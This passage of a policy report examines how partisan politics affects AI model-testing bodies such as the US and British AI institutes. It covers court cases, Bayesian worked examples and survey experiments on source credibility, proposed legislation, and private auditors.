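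Both Murphy and Kennedy bear some responsibility for the delay. Murphy suspended more appointments than the government thought necessary. Kennedy could have nominated recognized vaccine experts through the usual public process, and a court would have had little reason to block them. The government told the appeals court it was reluctant to make new appointments because Murphy might block those too. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) had raised the question of whether a lawful committee could be in place for that year's decisions on fall vaccines, and no such committee was in place through the June meeting.

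### How AI testing differs

The science of AI testing is much less mature than vaccine science. ACIP's charter lists the kinds of expertise its members need and the evidence they should consider, including how well a vaccine works, how safe it is and how much disease it could prevent. Murphy could use the charter to identify members who lacked the required expertise. There is no comparable agreement about who is qualified to judge whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, and NIST's guidance on measuring such help is still a draft. The appointment of a poorly qualified AI adviser would therefore be harder to challenge.

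The case for including dissenters is also stronger in AI because the field is immature. Specialists still disagree about which AI dangers deserve testing, and a panel drawn from one circle of researchers could easily miss a mistake they all shared. Appointing a few skeptics of catastrophic risk to an AI panel would be easier to justify than choosing five climate skeptics and nobody else for a climate panel.

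Outsiders also have less access to evidence about AI than to evidence about climate or vaccines. Climate scientists can check most claims against public temperature records and published research, and the pediatricians could write a rival schedule using studies that were already available. Vaccine makers hold important data, but they have to submit it to the FDA to get a license. AI developers decide whether to let the US institute test a model before release. Anyone can test the public version after release, but a warning may come too late to prevent the first misuse.

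If the US institute lost its independence, few organizations could replace it. AI testing has nothing like the network of medical societies behind the pediatricians' schedule. The British institute tests many of the same American models, and nonprofits such as METR also test models independently, but both depend largely on the developers for early access. Congress may also give less weight to a foreign government's findings.

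The institute also has much weaker legal protection than ACIP. Several federal laws give ACIP a role in deciding which vaccines people can get, and Murphy relied on those laws when he found that the CDC could not simply bypass it. The government can make decisions about AI models without consulting the institute, as it largely did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The House bill that would write the institute's role into law could change this if it required officials to consult the institute.

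The balance rule would help little, because it does not cover the institute's own staff. It does cover the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, but opponents of an unbalanced AI panel might struggle to show that it had harmed them. The people who sued over ACIP could point to unpaid work and other burdens caused by changes in its advice, while advice about AI has no such automatic effects.

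The law's disclosure rules might be more useful. If the Super Intelligence Force secretly asked a group of outside experts for joint recommendations, Young's ruling suggests the public could demand the group's records.

Even that protection depends on rules an administration can change. When Kennedy began replacing ACIP's members, federal regulations required agencies to write a plan for keeping each advisory committee balanced. Murphy used ACIP's plan as evidence that Kennedy had departed from normal practice. The government dropped the requirement in December 2025, so a judge reviewing a newer AI panel might have no plan to consult.

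Stronger legal protection would also have a drawback, because a court that suspended an AI testing body to protect its independence could leave the government without tests when it needed them. ACIP went more than six months without meeting after Murphy's ruling, but the country could fall back on a vaccine schedule that experts had developed over decades. AI developers can release several new models in six months, and earlier test results would not show whether those models were safe.

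## What a party label does to the credibility of a technical finding

Most people who hear that a government body has found an AI model dangerous cannot check the claim, so how much they believe it depends partly on what they think of the tester. A party label can change that opinion, and its effect depends on what they suspect the tester of doing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A testing body uses a test that reports danger for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the estimate the listener should hold after a warning:

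P(dangerous | warning) = P(warning | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(warning)

P means "probability" and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 are dangerous. The tester warns about 180 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones. Of the 260 warnings, 180 are correct, so a warning raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 69%. The tester gives the other 740 models an all-clear. Only 20 of those are dangerous, so an all-clear lowers the estimate to about 3%.

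Now suppose the listener thinks it 50% likely that the tester would warn whatever the test showed, perhaps because they associate the tester with a party that wants regulation. In 500 of the 1,000 cases, the tester is honest and issues 130 warnings, of which 90 are correct. In the other 500, the tester warns every time, and 100 of those warnings are correct. In total, 190 of the 630 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the listener's estimate that a model is dangerous to just 30%.

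An all-clear from the same tester loses no credibility, because a tester who always warned would never issue one. It must have come from an honest tester, who gives 370 all-clears and is wrong about 10 of them, so the estimate again falls to about 3%.

The effect reverses for a body that might give an all-clear whatever it finds, for example because its political superiors want to protect the industry. A warning from that body still raises the estimate to the full 69%. But 110 of its 870 all-clears concern dangerous models, so an all-clear lowers the estimate only to 13%.

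A listener might also doubt the tester's competence. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the results are no better than a coin toss, both warnings and all-clears become less convincing.

| What the listener believes about the tester | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 69% | 3% |
| 50% likely to warn whatever the result | 30% | 3% |
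| 50% likely to reassure whatever the result | 69% | 13% |
| 50% likely to be guessing | 37% | 10% |

Two people who start with the same estimate can therefore disagree widely after seeing the same result. For example, a Republican may suspect the US institute's scientists of exaggerating danger, while a Democrat may suspect the White House of making them play it down. If both start at 20%, a warning from the institute would move the Republican to 30% and the Democrat to 69%.

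A warning also affects what the listener thinks of the tester. In the example, 500 of the 630 warnings come from a biased tester, who always warns, so a listener who was 50% sure of bias should be 79% sure after hearing one. A listener who was equally unsure about bias but thought the model 80% likely to be dangerous would have expected an honest tester to warn, and should be only 57% sure of bias afterward. People who think a danger unlikely therefore have more reason to distrust a body that warns about it, even if they reason perfectly and the body has done nothing wrong.

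### What an unpublished result conveys

Silence can also be informative if listeners know that a test took place and have some idea why officials withheld the result. If officials withhold every result as a security precaution, silence is equally likely for dangerous and safe models, so a listener's estimate that the model is dangerous should stay at 20%. If they publish every all-clear and withhold every warning, silence means that the test found danger, and the estimate should rise to 69%. A listener who thinks the two policies are equally likely should end up at 30%.

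Officials reportedly paused all of the US institute's public reports, which looks more like a general halt than selective withholding. If they later released only favorable findings about American models, readers could reasonably take silence about a particular model as bad news. But outsiders often won't know that the institute tested a model, and they can then infer almost nothing from its silence.

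The halt has another cost. It hides any all-clears that could have shown skeptics that the institute does not always warn.

### Experiments on partisan sources

Experiments give a better idea than Bayes' rule of how much a party label matters in practice, because people do not follow the rule exactly and few would put a number on their suspicion of a tester.

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five fictional scientists from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly varied each scientist's gender, field, seniority and university. A short Twitter biography and a real tweet indicated the scientist's politics, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican.

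Respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible. Compared with them, moderate Democrats were rated 7% lower, strong Democrats 11% lower, moderate Republicans 9% lower and strong Republicans 39% lower. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. The scientists' tweets covered different subjects, so the much lower rating for strong Republicans may partly reflect what their tweets said.

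The penalties were largest when the scientist and the respondent favored different parties. Democrats rated strong Republicans 60% below neutral scientists, and Republicans rated strong Democrats 26% below. Republicans rated moderate Republicans 3% above neutral scientists, so a mild party label can slightly help a scientist with one party's supporters while hurting them with the other's.

The scientists were about equally credible whether or not the tweet concerned their own field, so expertise gave them no clear protection. In a separate task, economists who shared research on a politically charged subject lost credibility with some respondents, even when nothing indicated the economists' party. AI testers could also lose credibility just by working on a subject that listeners associate with the other party.

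Journalists, who pass test results on to the public, also reacted to scientists' party leanings. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 135 journalists from several countries, who rated strong Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. They rated strong Democrats 5% less credible, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But 62% of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them rated Democratic scientists 18% to 28% lower, depending on the question.

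Organizations can acquire a party label too. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half of them saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

The endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63, which are large effects for one short message. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. Zhang also offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID-19 variants from several sources, and the endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s articles from 37% to 23%.

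Trump supporters thought *Nature* both biased and less well informed, and the second judgment is more like the last row of the table. Suspicion of bias alone would weaken only findings that suit the favored party. But if people doubted a testing body's knowledge, they would discount its all-clears as well as its warnings.

The endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who had not expected it as among those who were sure it had happened. Zhang takes this as a sign that people were learning something new about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics. If so, a single partisan act does the most harm to a body with a reputation for neutrality.

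The damage may not spread far beyond the organization. Zhang found small reductions in Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) confirmed the harm to *Nature* but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists in general.

The endorsement also had no significant effect on whether participants believed a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Many participants had probably heard that claim before and didn't need to rely on the journal. They would be much less likely to have a firm opinion about a new AI model.

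*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a party label makes arguments less persuasive. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one common misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold.

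Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw this warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share who completely changed their minds was 34% without the warning and 22% with it.

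A milder warning that left out Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. A warning that AI systems may be biased, without saying in which direction, had no significant effect. Participants therefore reacted to the idea that ChatGPT favored the other party, not to the general possibility of error.

All the statements about Altman were true. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans learned that he had donated $200,000 to help reelect Biden. Critics of a testing body could choose true facts about its staff in the same way, and might be able to give the same person either party's label.

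ChatGPT still persuaded many of the people who had seen the strong warning, although they wrote and argued more. It gave reasons they could judge for themselves. If an institute published only a verdict, readers would have little to judge except the institute's reputation, and a party label might do more damage.

### When the source matters less

People don't always care who delivers a message. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a positive or negative text about AI's environmental effects from a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised the belief that AI would help the environment by 20 points when it came from a scientist and 21 from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28 points from a scientist and 30 from a journalist. The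 messenger made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI features.

This result is compatible with the experiments on partisan sources because neither messenger had a party label. It suggests that content matters much more than the type of messenger when people have no particular reason to distrust either messenger.

Supporting a policy may also damage scientists' credibility less than supporting a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating policies. According to Alabrese and colleagues, the exception was support for nuclear power. An AI tester who recommended more testing might therefore keep most people's trust, as long as those people did not already associate the recommendation with one party.

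People who trust scientists less may still give weight to what scientists say. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova with 1,054 Americans. Conservatives rated a claim about human-caused climate change as more accurate when it came from an environmental or agricultural scientist than when it had no source. The sample was not nationally representative, and the effects were modest.

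A government scientist could sometimes persuade both parties even during a partisan dispute. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an experiment from October 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intention to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points, with no significant difference between the parties. An endorsement from Trump lowered it by about nine points and divided the parties. Adding Fauci's endorsement to Trump's cancelled both effects.

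Increasing trust in scientists generally seems harder. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of 7,800 Americans in which Vukašin Gligorić and colleagues tested five messages meant to raise conservatives' trust. None of them worked, including one that presented conservative scientists. This casts some doubt on whether a testing body could gain Republican voters' trust just by publicizing its Republican staff. But the messages were short, and years of experience with a body might have more effect.

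### The long-run gap in trust in scientists

A testing body's reputation probably depends partly on how much people trust scientists in general. In October 2025, Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to express a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, according to Harvard Kennedy School. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Republicans had higher trust until about 2000 and fell behind Democrats around 2008.

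*Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reversal mainly to changes in who belongs to each party. For more than 50 years, religious people and people without college degrees have trusted scientists less than other Americans. Many of them moved to the Republican Party, so average trust among Republicans could fall even if no individual's trust changed.

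Party membership usually changes gradually, so it is unlikely to explain sudden shifts in trust. Smith and Milkoreit (2024), in *Rapidly Diverging Public Trust in Science in the United States*, found that the gap in trust between liberals and conservatives had widened rapidly since 2018, as conservatives lost trust in science and liberals gained it. People changing parties could have produced much of the long-run gap, and the pandemic could then have widened it quickly.

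In *Who's Afraid to Share Science in Their Listserv?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the Democratic pollster Emily Garner said Republicans' trust in scientists collapsed during the pandemic because scientists became messengers for policies that divided the parties. She also said people generally think scientists mean well but are less sure that scientists can recognize their own biases. A listener with that doubt could discount a tester's warning without thinking the tester was lying.

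Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats thought the gap between the parties in trust in scientists was more than twice its actual size, because they greatly underestimated Republicans' trust. Democratic officials who make this mistake might not try to convince Republicans who would listen.

The party gap in trust in science may not fully extend to an AI testing body. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats of academic science, but that 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were confident in research by private industry. The ideological gap in opinions of AI scientists was also small in early 2025. The party gap in trust in AI testers might depend on whether the public sees them as academics, government officials or former industry researchers.

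### Do these results apply to an AI testing institute?

No published experiment appears to test how a party label affects belief in an AI evaluation institute's findings. The closest study is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation, and Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. These preferences did not differ between people on the left and the right.

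The result is encouraging for public testing, but the proposals had no party labels, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people would believe a test result. Only about one in seven participants was American, so a divide in the United States might not show up in the combined figures.

The institute also differs from the scientists in the tweets and the editors of *Nature*, who chose to take sides. It has not endorsed a candidate, and its critics have mostly pointed to its staff's associations or the officials who control it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is a better comparison, because someone else supplied the party label.

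People seem to trust the government more on AI when their own party runs it, so a government body's party label, unlike the labels in these experiments, can change after an election.

Organizations can lose credibility just by reporting something unwelcome. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged news headlines with the help of credibility ratings from Ground News, a service that compares news coverage. The ratings worked well when a headline matched the reader's ideology, but readers discounted them when it did not. If people treat AI tests the same way, those who doubt the danger will be the hardest to convince, whatever they know about the institute's politics.

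Some distrust of the institute may have nothing to do with party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both companies' self-assessments and direct government testing. The paper argues for private auditors, so it is not a neutral source for this result.

People may also rely less on the source when they can understand the evidence. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups that heard arguments for regulating AI. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants saw its warnings about future problems as conjecture. The second replaced those names with an account of the Hugging Face break-in and was much more persuasive. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, so this is only weak evidence that describing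 what a model did is more persuasive than citing someone's opinion.

The experiments suggest that a party label would probably reduce belief in the institute's findings among supporters of the other party, but they are a poor basis for predicting by how much. Most of them measured reactions minutes after a single message, and Zhang did not test whether the loss of trust lasted. If people heard the label repeatedly for years, it could reduce their belief further, or they could stop paying attention to it.

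Any loss of credibility could also be more serious for the institute than for *Nature*. Trump supporters who avoided *Nature* could choose an article from the Mayo Clinic, but people would have few other sources on an unreleased AI model.

### Legislators, companies and foreign institutes

Legislators and companies can act on the institute's warnings directly, so the warnings can matter even if most of the public ignores them. Both groups have other ways to judge a finding and other reasons to distrust it.

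Legislators can question the testers, ask for classified details and consult their own advisers, but they also have to consider their party's leaders and voters. A legislator might believe a warning and still dismiss it in public, so public statements are a poor measure of whether legislators trust a warning.

Legislators may also value a report because it supports something they already want, as Republican Senator Ted Budd did with the institute's reports on Chinese models. If the institute found a serious danger in a leading American model, that would be a harder test of Republican trust.

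AI companies can often check a finding themselves. If the institute reports a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can try it, and the testers' politics don't affect whether it works. A party label could matter more when a company decides whether to give the institute access. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) treats access as one of the main things a public body needs, along with resources and competence. A company might refuse a voluntary testing agreement if it expected hostile officials to use the results against it.

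Companies also use the institute's findings to persuade others. During the dispute over export controls, Anthropic cited the institute's praise for its safeguards. Skeptics should find this more convincing than praise from a friendly government, because the administration was in conflict with Anthropic and had no obvious reason to favor it. But the public heard about the finding from Anthropic, which had good reason to mention favorable results and leave out any unfavorable ones.

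Foreign institutes have more reason to care whether American testers favor American companies than whether they are Democrats or Republicans. Because the US institute also promotes American interests abroad, British testers might suspect it of being hard on Chinese models and easy on American ones. By the logic of the worked example, they should then discount its warnings about Chinese models but give full weight to a warning about an American one.

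If the American institute described its methods in detail, British testers could try to repeat the result, and they would learn more from that than from the institute's reputation.

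## Arrangements meant to keep technical advice out of party conflict

Legislators and ministers have tried several ways to protect technical bodies from party conflict, but most protect only one part of the process, such as appointments or publication. Steady support from politicians in more than one party has the best record, although the evidence comes from very few bodies. Giving a body a formal role in decisions also seems to help. Legal protection from dismissal became much less dependable in the United States in June 2026. Private auditing of AI companies is too new to judge. The balance rule for advisory committees does not cover the US institute's staff.

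### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *What is the OTA?* describes a bipartisan board of six representatives and six senators. Any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority-party member. OTA therefore served both parties, and a report that openly favored one would have annoyed people whose support it needed.

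The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took some years to become neutral. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), one early director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked the office's direction. The next, John Gibbons, kept it out of controversy, and its work shifted toward gathering information. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, and attributed much of that credibility to its efforts to avoid "taking firm stands on policy issues".

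Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 anyway. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber connects experts' strategies to the structure of the institutions they work in. He argues that neutrality helped OTA survive party politics, but budget politics ended it. Cato Unbound quotes his judgment that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". Members could do without an OTA report, but they would notice within days if a sibling agency such as the Congressional Budget Office were gone, because it estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves.

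Republicans had just won control of both chambers of Congress, so party may have played some part in the decision to cut funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). But if Bimber is right, the arrangement protected OTA's credibility without protecting its funding. Neutrality may even have made the office easier to cut, because nobody had a strong reason to defend an office that never took sides.

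Congress has also found it hard to replace the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Government Accountability Office now has a technology assessment team, and Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) discusses proposals for a successor. R Street Institute's *Testimony concerning prospects for increasing scientific and technical expertise in Congress* describes a bipartisan movement to give Congress more expertise and a lack of consensus on whether to revive OTA or expand another office.

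### Protection from dismissal

Congress has often protected officials by giving them fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for a stated cause. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

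On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had supported protections against removal at many agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

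It is unclear whether Congress could still protect the head of a testing body from dismissal. The Court based its ruling on the FTC's executive power to make binding rules, judge cases and sue companies. The US institute does none of these things, and the Court accepted that some offices might have no executive power. But the institute's director is probably an "inferior officer", an official whom a department head appoints and supervises, and the Court did not decide whether Congress can restrict the dismissal of such officers. The law professor Gillian Metzger told ABA Journal that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad".

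People who want a stronger institute face a tradeoff between its power and its independence. If Congress let the institute block the release of dangerous models, the institute would be exercising executive power over companies, and the president would almost certainly have to be able to remove its director at will. An institute that can only run voluntary tests has a better legal claim to independence.

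The Congressional Research Service sets out other options for Congress, including requiring the Senate to confirm the institute's director, which would give senators some influence over the choice. A confirmation hearing would probably have brought Collin Burns's work at Anthropic to the White House's attention before he started. It would also have delayed the appointment, and the institute has lacked a permanent director since July.

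Congress could require a commission with several members to have a minimum number present, or votes from both parties, before it acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. The federal vaccine committee's long gap without meetings shows how serious such delays can be.

Procedural rules may be more promising. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A law requiring the institute to publish a summary of each unclassified evaluation by a deadline would be similar, although it would apply to only one body. It would protect the findings without making any official harder to dismiss. Congress would need an exception for dangerous details, which officials could apply too broadly.

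### Bills to establish the US institute in law

Lawmakers in both parties want the institute to have a legal mandate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had unanimously approved Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act. The committee recorded the June vote as 29 to 0. Members also accepted amendments from Democrats, including one that would have the institute track AI systems' ability to do AI research on their own. There is no sign that the full House has voted on the bill.

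The table below shows how the bill, as Obernolte introduced it, would affect each of the ways politicians can influence the institute. The provisions come from the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee later adopted a replacement text with changes it described as conforming and technical.

| Link | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoints a qualified director, with no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
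| Staffing | The secretary can hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules |
| Mandate | The institute evaluates American models and those of foreign adversaries for national and economic security risks |
| Influence | The director joins any White House process on AI policy and can send assessments directly to the National Security Council |
| Publication | The director may publish evaluations but needs a developer's consent to release information it supplied |
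| Accountability | The secretary reports to Congress each year on the institute's budget, goals and staffing gaps |
| Duration | The law expires after five years |

The bill would strengthen the institute's mandate and influence most. A president could no longer drop the mandate alone, and the director would have a right to take part in discussions like those over Anthropic's models, in which the institute was only peripherally involved. This would give the institute some of the formal role that OTA lacked, although other officials could ignore the director's advice.

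But the bill would not have prevented either of the disputes that raised the most concern about political control. The Commerce Department could still have dropped Burns without explanation. Officials could still have paused the institute's reports, because the bill makes publication optional and leaves the decision to a director the secretary can dismiss. Budd, the Republican senator who asked the White House to let the institute publish, would have no stronger legal argument under the bill than before.

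The five-year limit would give Congress a chance to correct mistakes in a fast-moving field when it renewed the law. But a hostile majority could easily close the institute by letting the law expire.

In 2024, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill. According to Transformer, the Senate Commerce Committee approved it with several amendments from Republican Ted Cruz. One would have required the president to forbid federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way".

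Even after the amendment, Cruz and a few other Republicans resisted passing the bill that year, and its sponsors failed to attach it to the annual defense bill (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee. Young and Cantwell reintroduced the proposal in February 2026, using the Trump administration's new name for the institute (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The new name removed an association with Biden, but a few determined opponents can still stop a bill with sponsors from both parties.

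The broader Great American AI Act would also write the institute into law. The draft would have the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). None of these proposals appears to do much to stop a president from replacing the director.

The institute may soon have more organized defenders in Congress. On November 19, 2026, House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that will bring in outside experts and push bipartisan legislation. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), as is one of its three chairs. If the caucus remains mostly Democratic, its support could strengthen the party label on AI safety.

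### The British institute

The British institute is the clearest example of an AI testing body that kept political support after another party took power. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Less than four months later, the American institute was also renamed without the word "safety". A center-left government made the British change, so dropping the word need not reflect hostility from the right.

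In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing in other ways. He also set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said the country could not ignore risks from AI models themselves.

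Parties easily divide over bias and free speech. In the United States, state legislators split over discrimination rules, and Cruz's amendment targeted similar language. Kyle left these subjects to others, which gave the institute a mandate that a later Conservative government could more easily accept. But people who worry most about bias have to look elsewhere for tests, and a minister could use the same reasoning to remove any subject that became controversial.

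Several advisers also served governments of both parties. Matt Clifford helped Sunak's government organize its AI summit and launch the institute, and advised the next prime minister, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). His successor, Jade Leung, led governance work at OpenAI before joining the government.

The institute's present director, Henry de Zoete, is an even clearer example. He was Sunak's AI adviser and led the institute's creation, according to his government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He had earlier advised a Conservative education secretary and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). The Labour government gave him a civil service post in March 2026. He became the institute's director in August (UKTN, 2026,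 *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). The Trump administration seems very unlikely to have chosen the Biden adviser who founded the American institute to run it.

At least one prominent objection by British politicians to links with Anthropic was about a conflict of interest. Clifford took what the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a global lobbying role with the company while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In a letter, the committee said this created "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had put in place, a question officials can answer without discussing anyone's party.

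A minister who wanted to close or silence the institute would probably face few legal obstacles, so its legal design cannot explain why it survived. Kyle changed its name and priorities by instruction. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister's reply emphasized that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

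Weaker party division is the more likely explanation. Labour had not promised to undo the Conservatives' work on AI safety, while Trump had campaigned on canceling Biden's AI order. The British institute's larger budget and staff may also have made it more useful to ministers. These explanations are hard to separate after only one change of government. The American institute also survived a change of party and kept testing models, but it lost much of its stability and stopped publishing evaluations.

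If party division is the main cause, other countries cannot get the same result by copying the British institute's structure. They could still copy the practice of appointing people who had worked for the other side. Politicians can do this without a new law, which also means their successors can easily stop.

### International panels

An international panel can give politicians evidence that no domestic party controls. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to support the widely disputed claim that danger could come from AI models themselves. This meant he did not have to rely only on his own officials. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI too.

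Climate science gives little reason to expect such panels to prevent party conflict in the United States. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reviewed the evidence since 1988, but the American parties divided over it anyway. Trust in international bodies can also differ by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, Democrats trusted the European Union on AI much more than Republicans did. A report with foreign backing might therefore be least persuasive to the Americans who already distrust domestic experts.

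Reviews of research also cannot replace tests of unreleased models. A panel can assess whether a type of danger is plausible, but a government that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous still needs someone with access to it.

### Private evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. Six AI companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. A president cannot dismiss a private evaluator's staff or change its research priorities by decree, so private testers could continue their work if a new government closed or silenced the US institute.

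Evaluators depend instead on the companies whose models they examine. A company decides which models an evaluator can examine, for how long, and which internal records the evaluator can see. It may also pay the evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator can publish. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften a damaging report, even if nobody asks for changes. Auditors of company accounts have long faced the same problem, because the firm they examine is also their client.

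The White House's arrangements leave the companies with much of the responsibility for safety. In September, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

The draft Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their risk frameworks and reports. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit whether they met these transparency requirements. Developers might still pick the most lenient auditor unless officials assigned auditors or closely checked their work.

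The US institute would certify these auditors, which would again expose them to political pressure. The commerce secretary would appoint the institute's director, so an administration that distrusted a group of evaluators could try to deny them certification. Companies could also influence auditors through their contracts.

Obernolte's narrower bill would bar governments from regulating a developer's related activities with information the developer gave the institute. Companies would probably share more under that rule. But if they revealed a serious danger, officials would need other evidence before imposing restrictions.

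Moving evaluations out of government does not prevent them from acquiring a party label, because many private evaluators come from the same small field as the government's testers. Critics who objected to Paul Christiano's ties to effective altruism could object to private evaluators with similar ties.

Public and private testers could still make each other more credible if people suspected them of opposite biases. A skeptic might think that a government institute exaggerates danger and that a company's auditor plays it down. If the two agreed about a model, the suspected biases would make it hard to explain away the auditor's result when both warned of danger, or the institute's when both found the model safe. This works only if the two run separate tests and neither can stop the other from publishing.

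So far there is no record of whether auditors keep their access after an unwelcome report, which would be a good test of their independence.

### Insulation and democratic control

If politicians cannot remove experts, voters have no obvious way to remove them either. The Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoning that voters choose the president, who must be able to dismiss the officials exercising presidential power. Otherwise, officials could make unpopular decisions and nobody would answer to the public for them. The Court added that freeing officials from the president often makes them more dependent on Congress. OTA, which Congress controlled and then defunded, is in some ways an example of that dependence.

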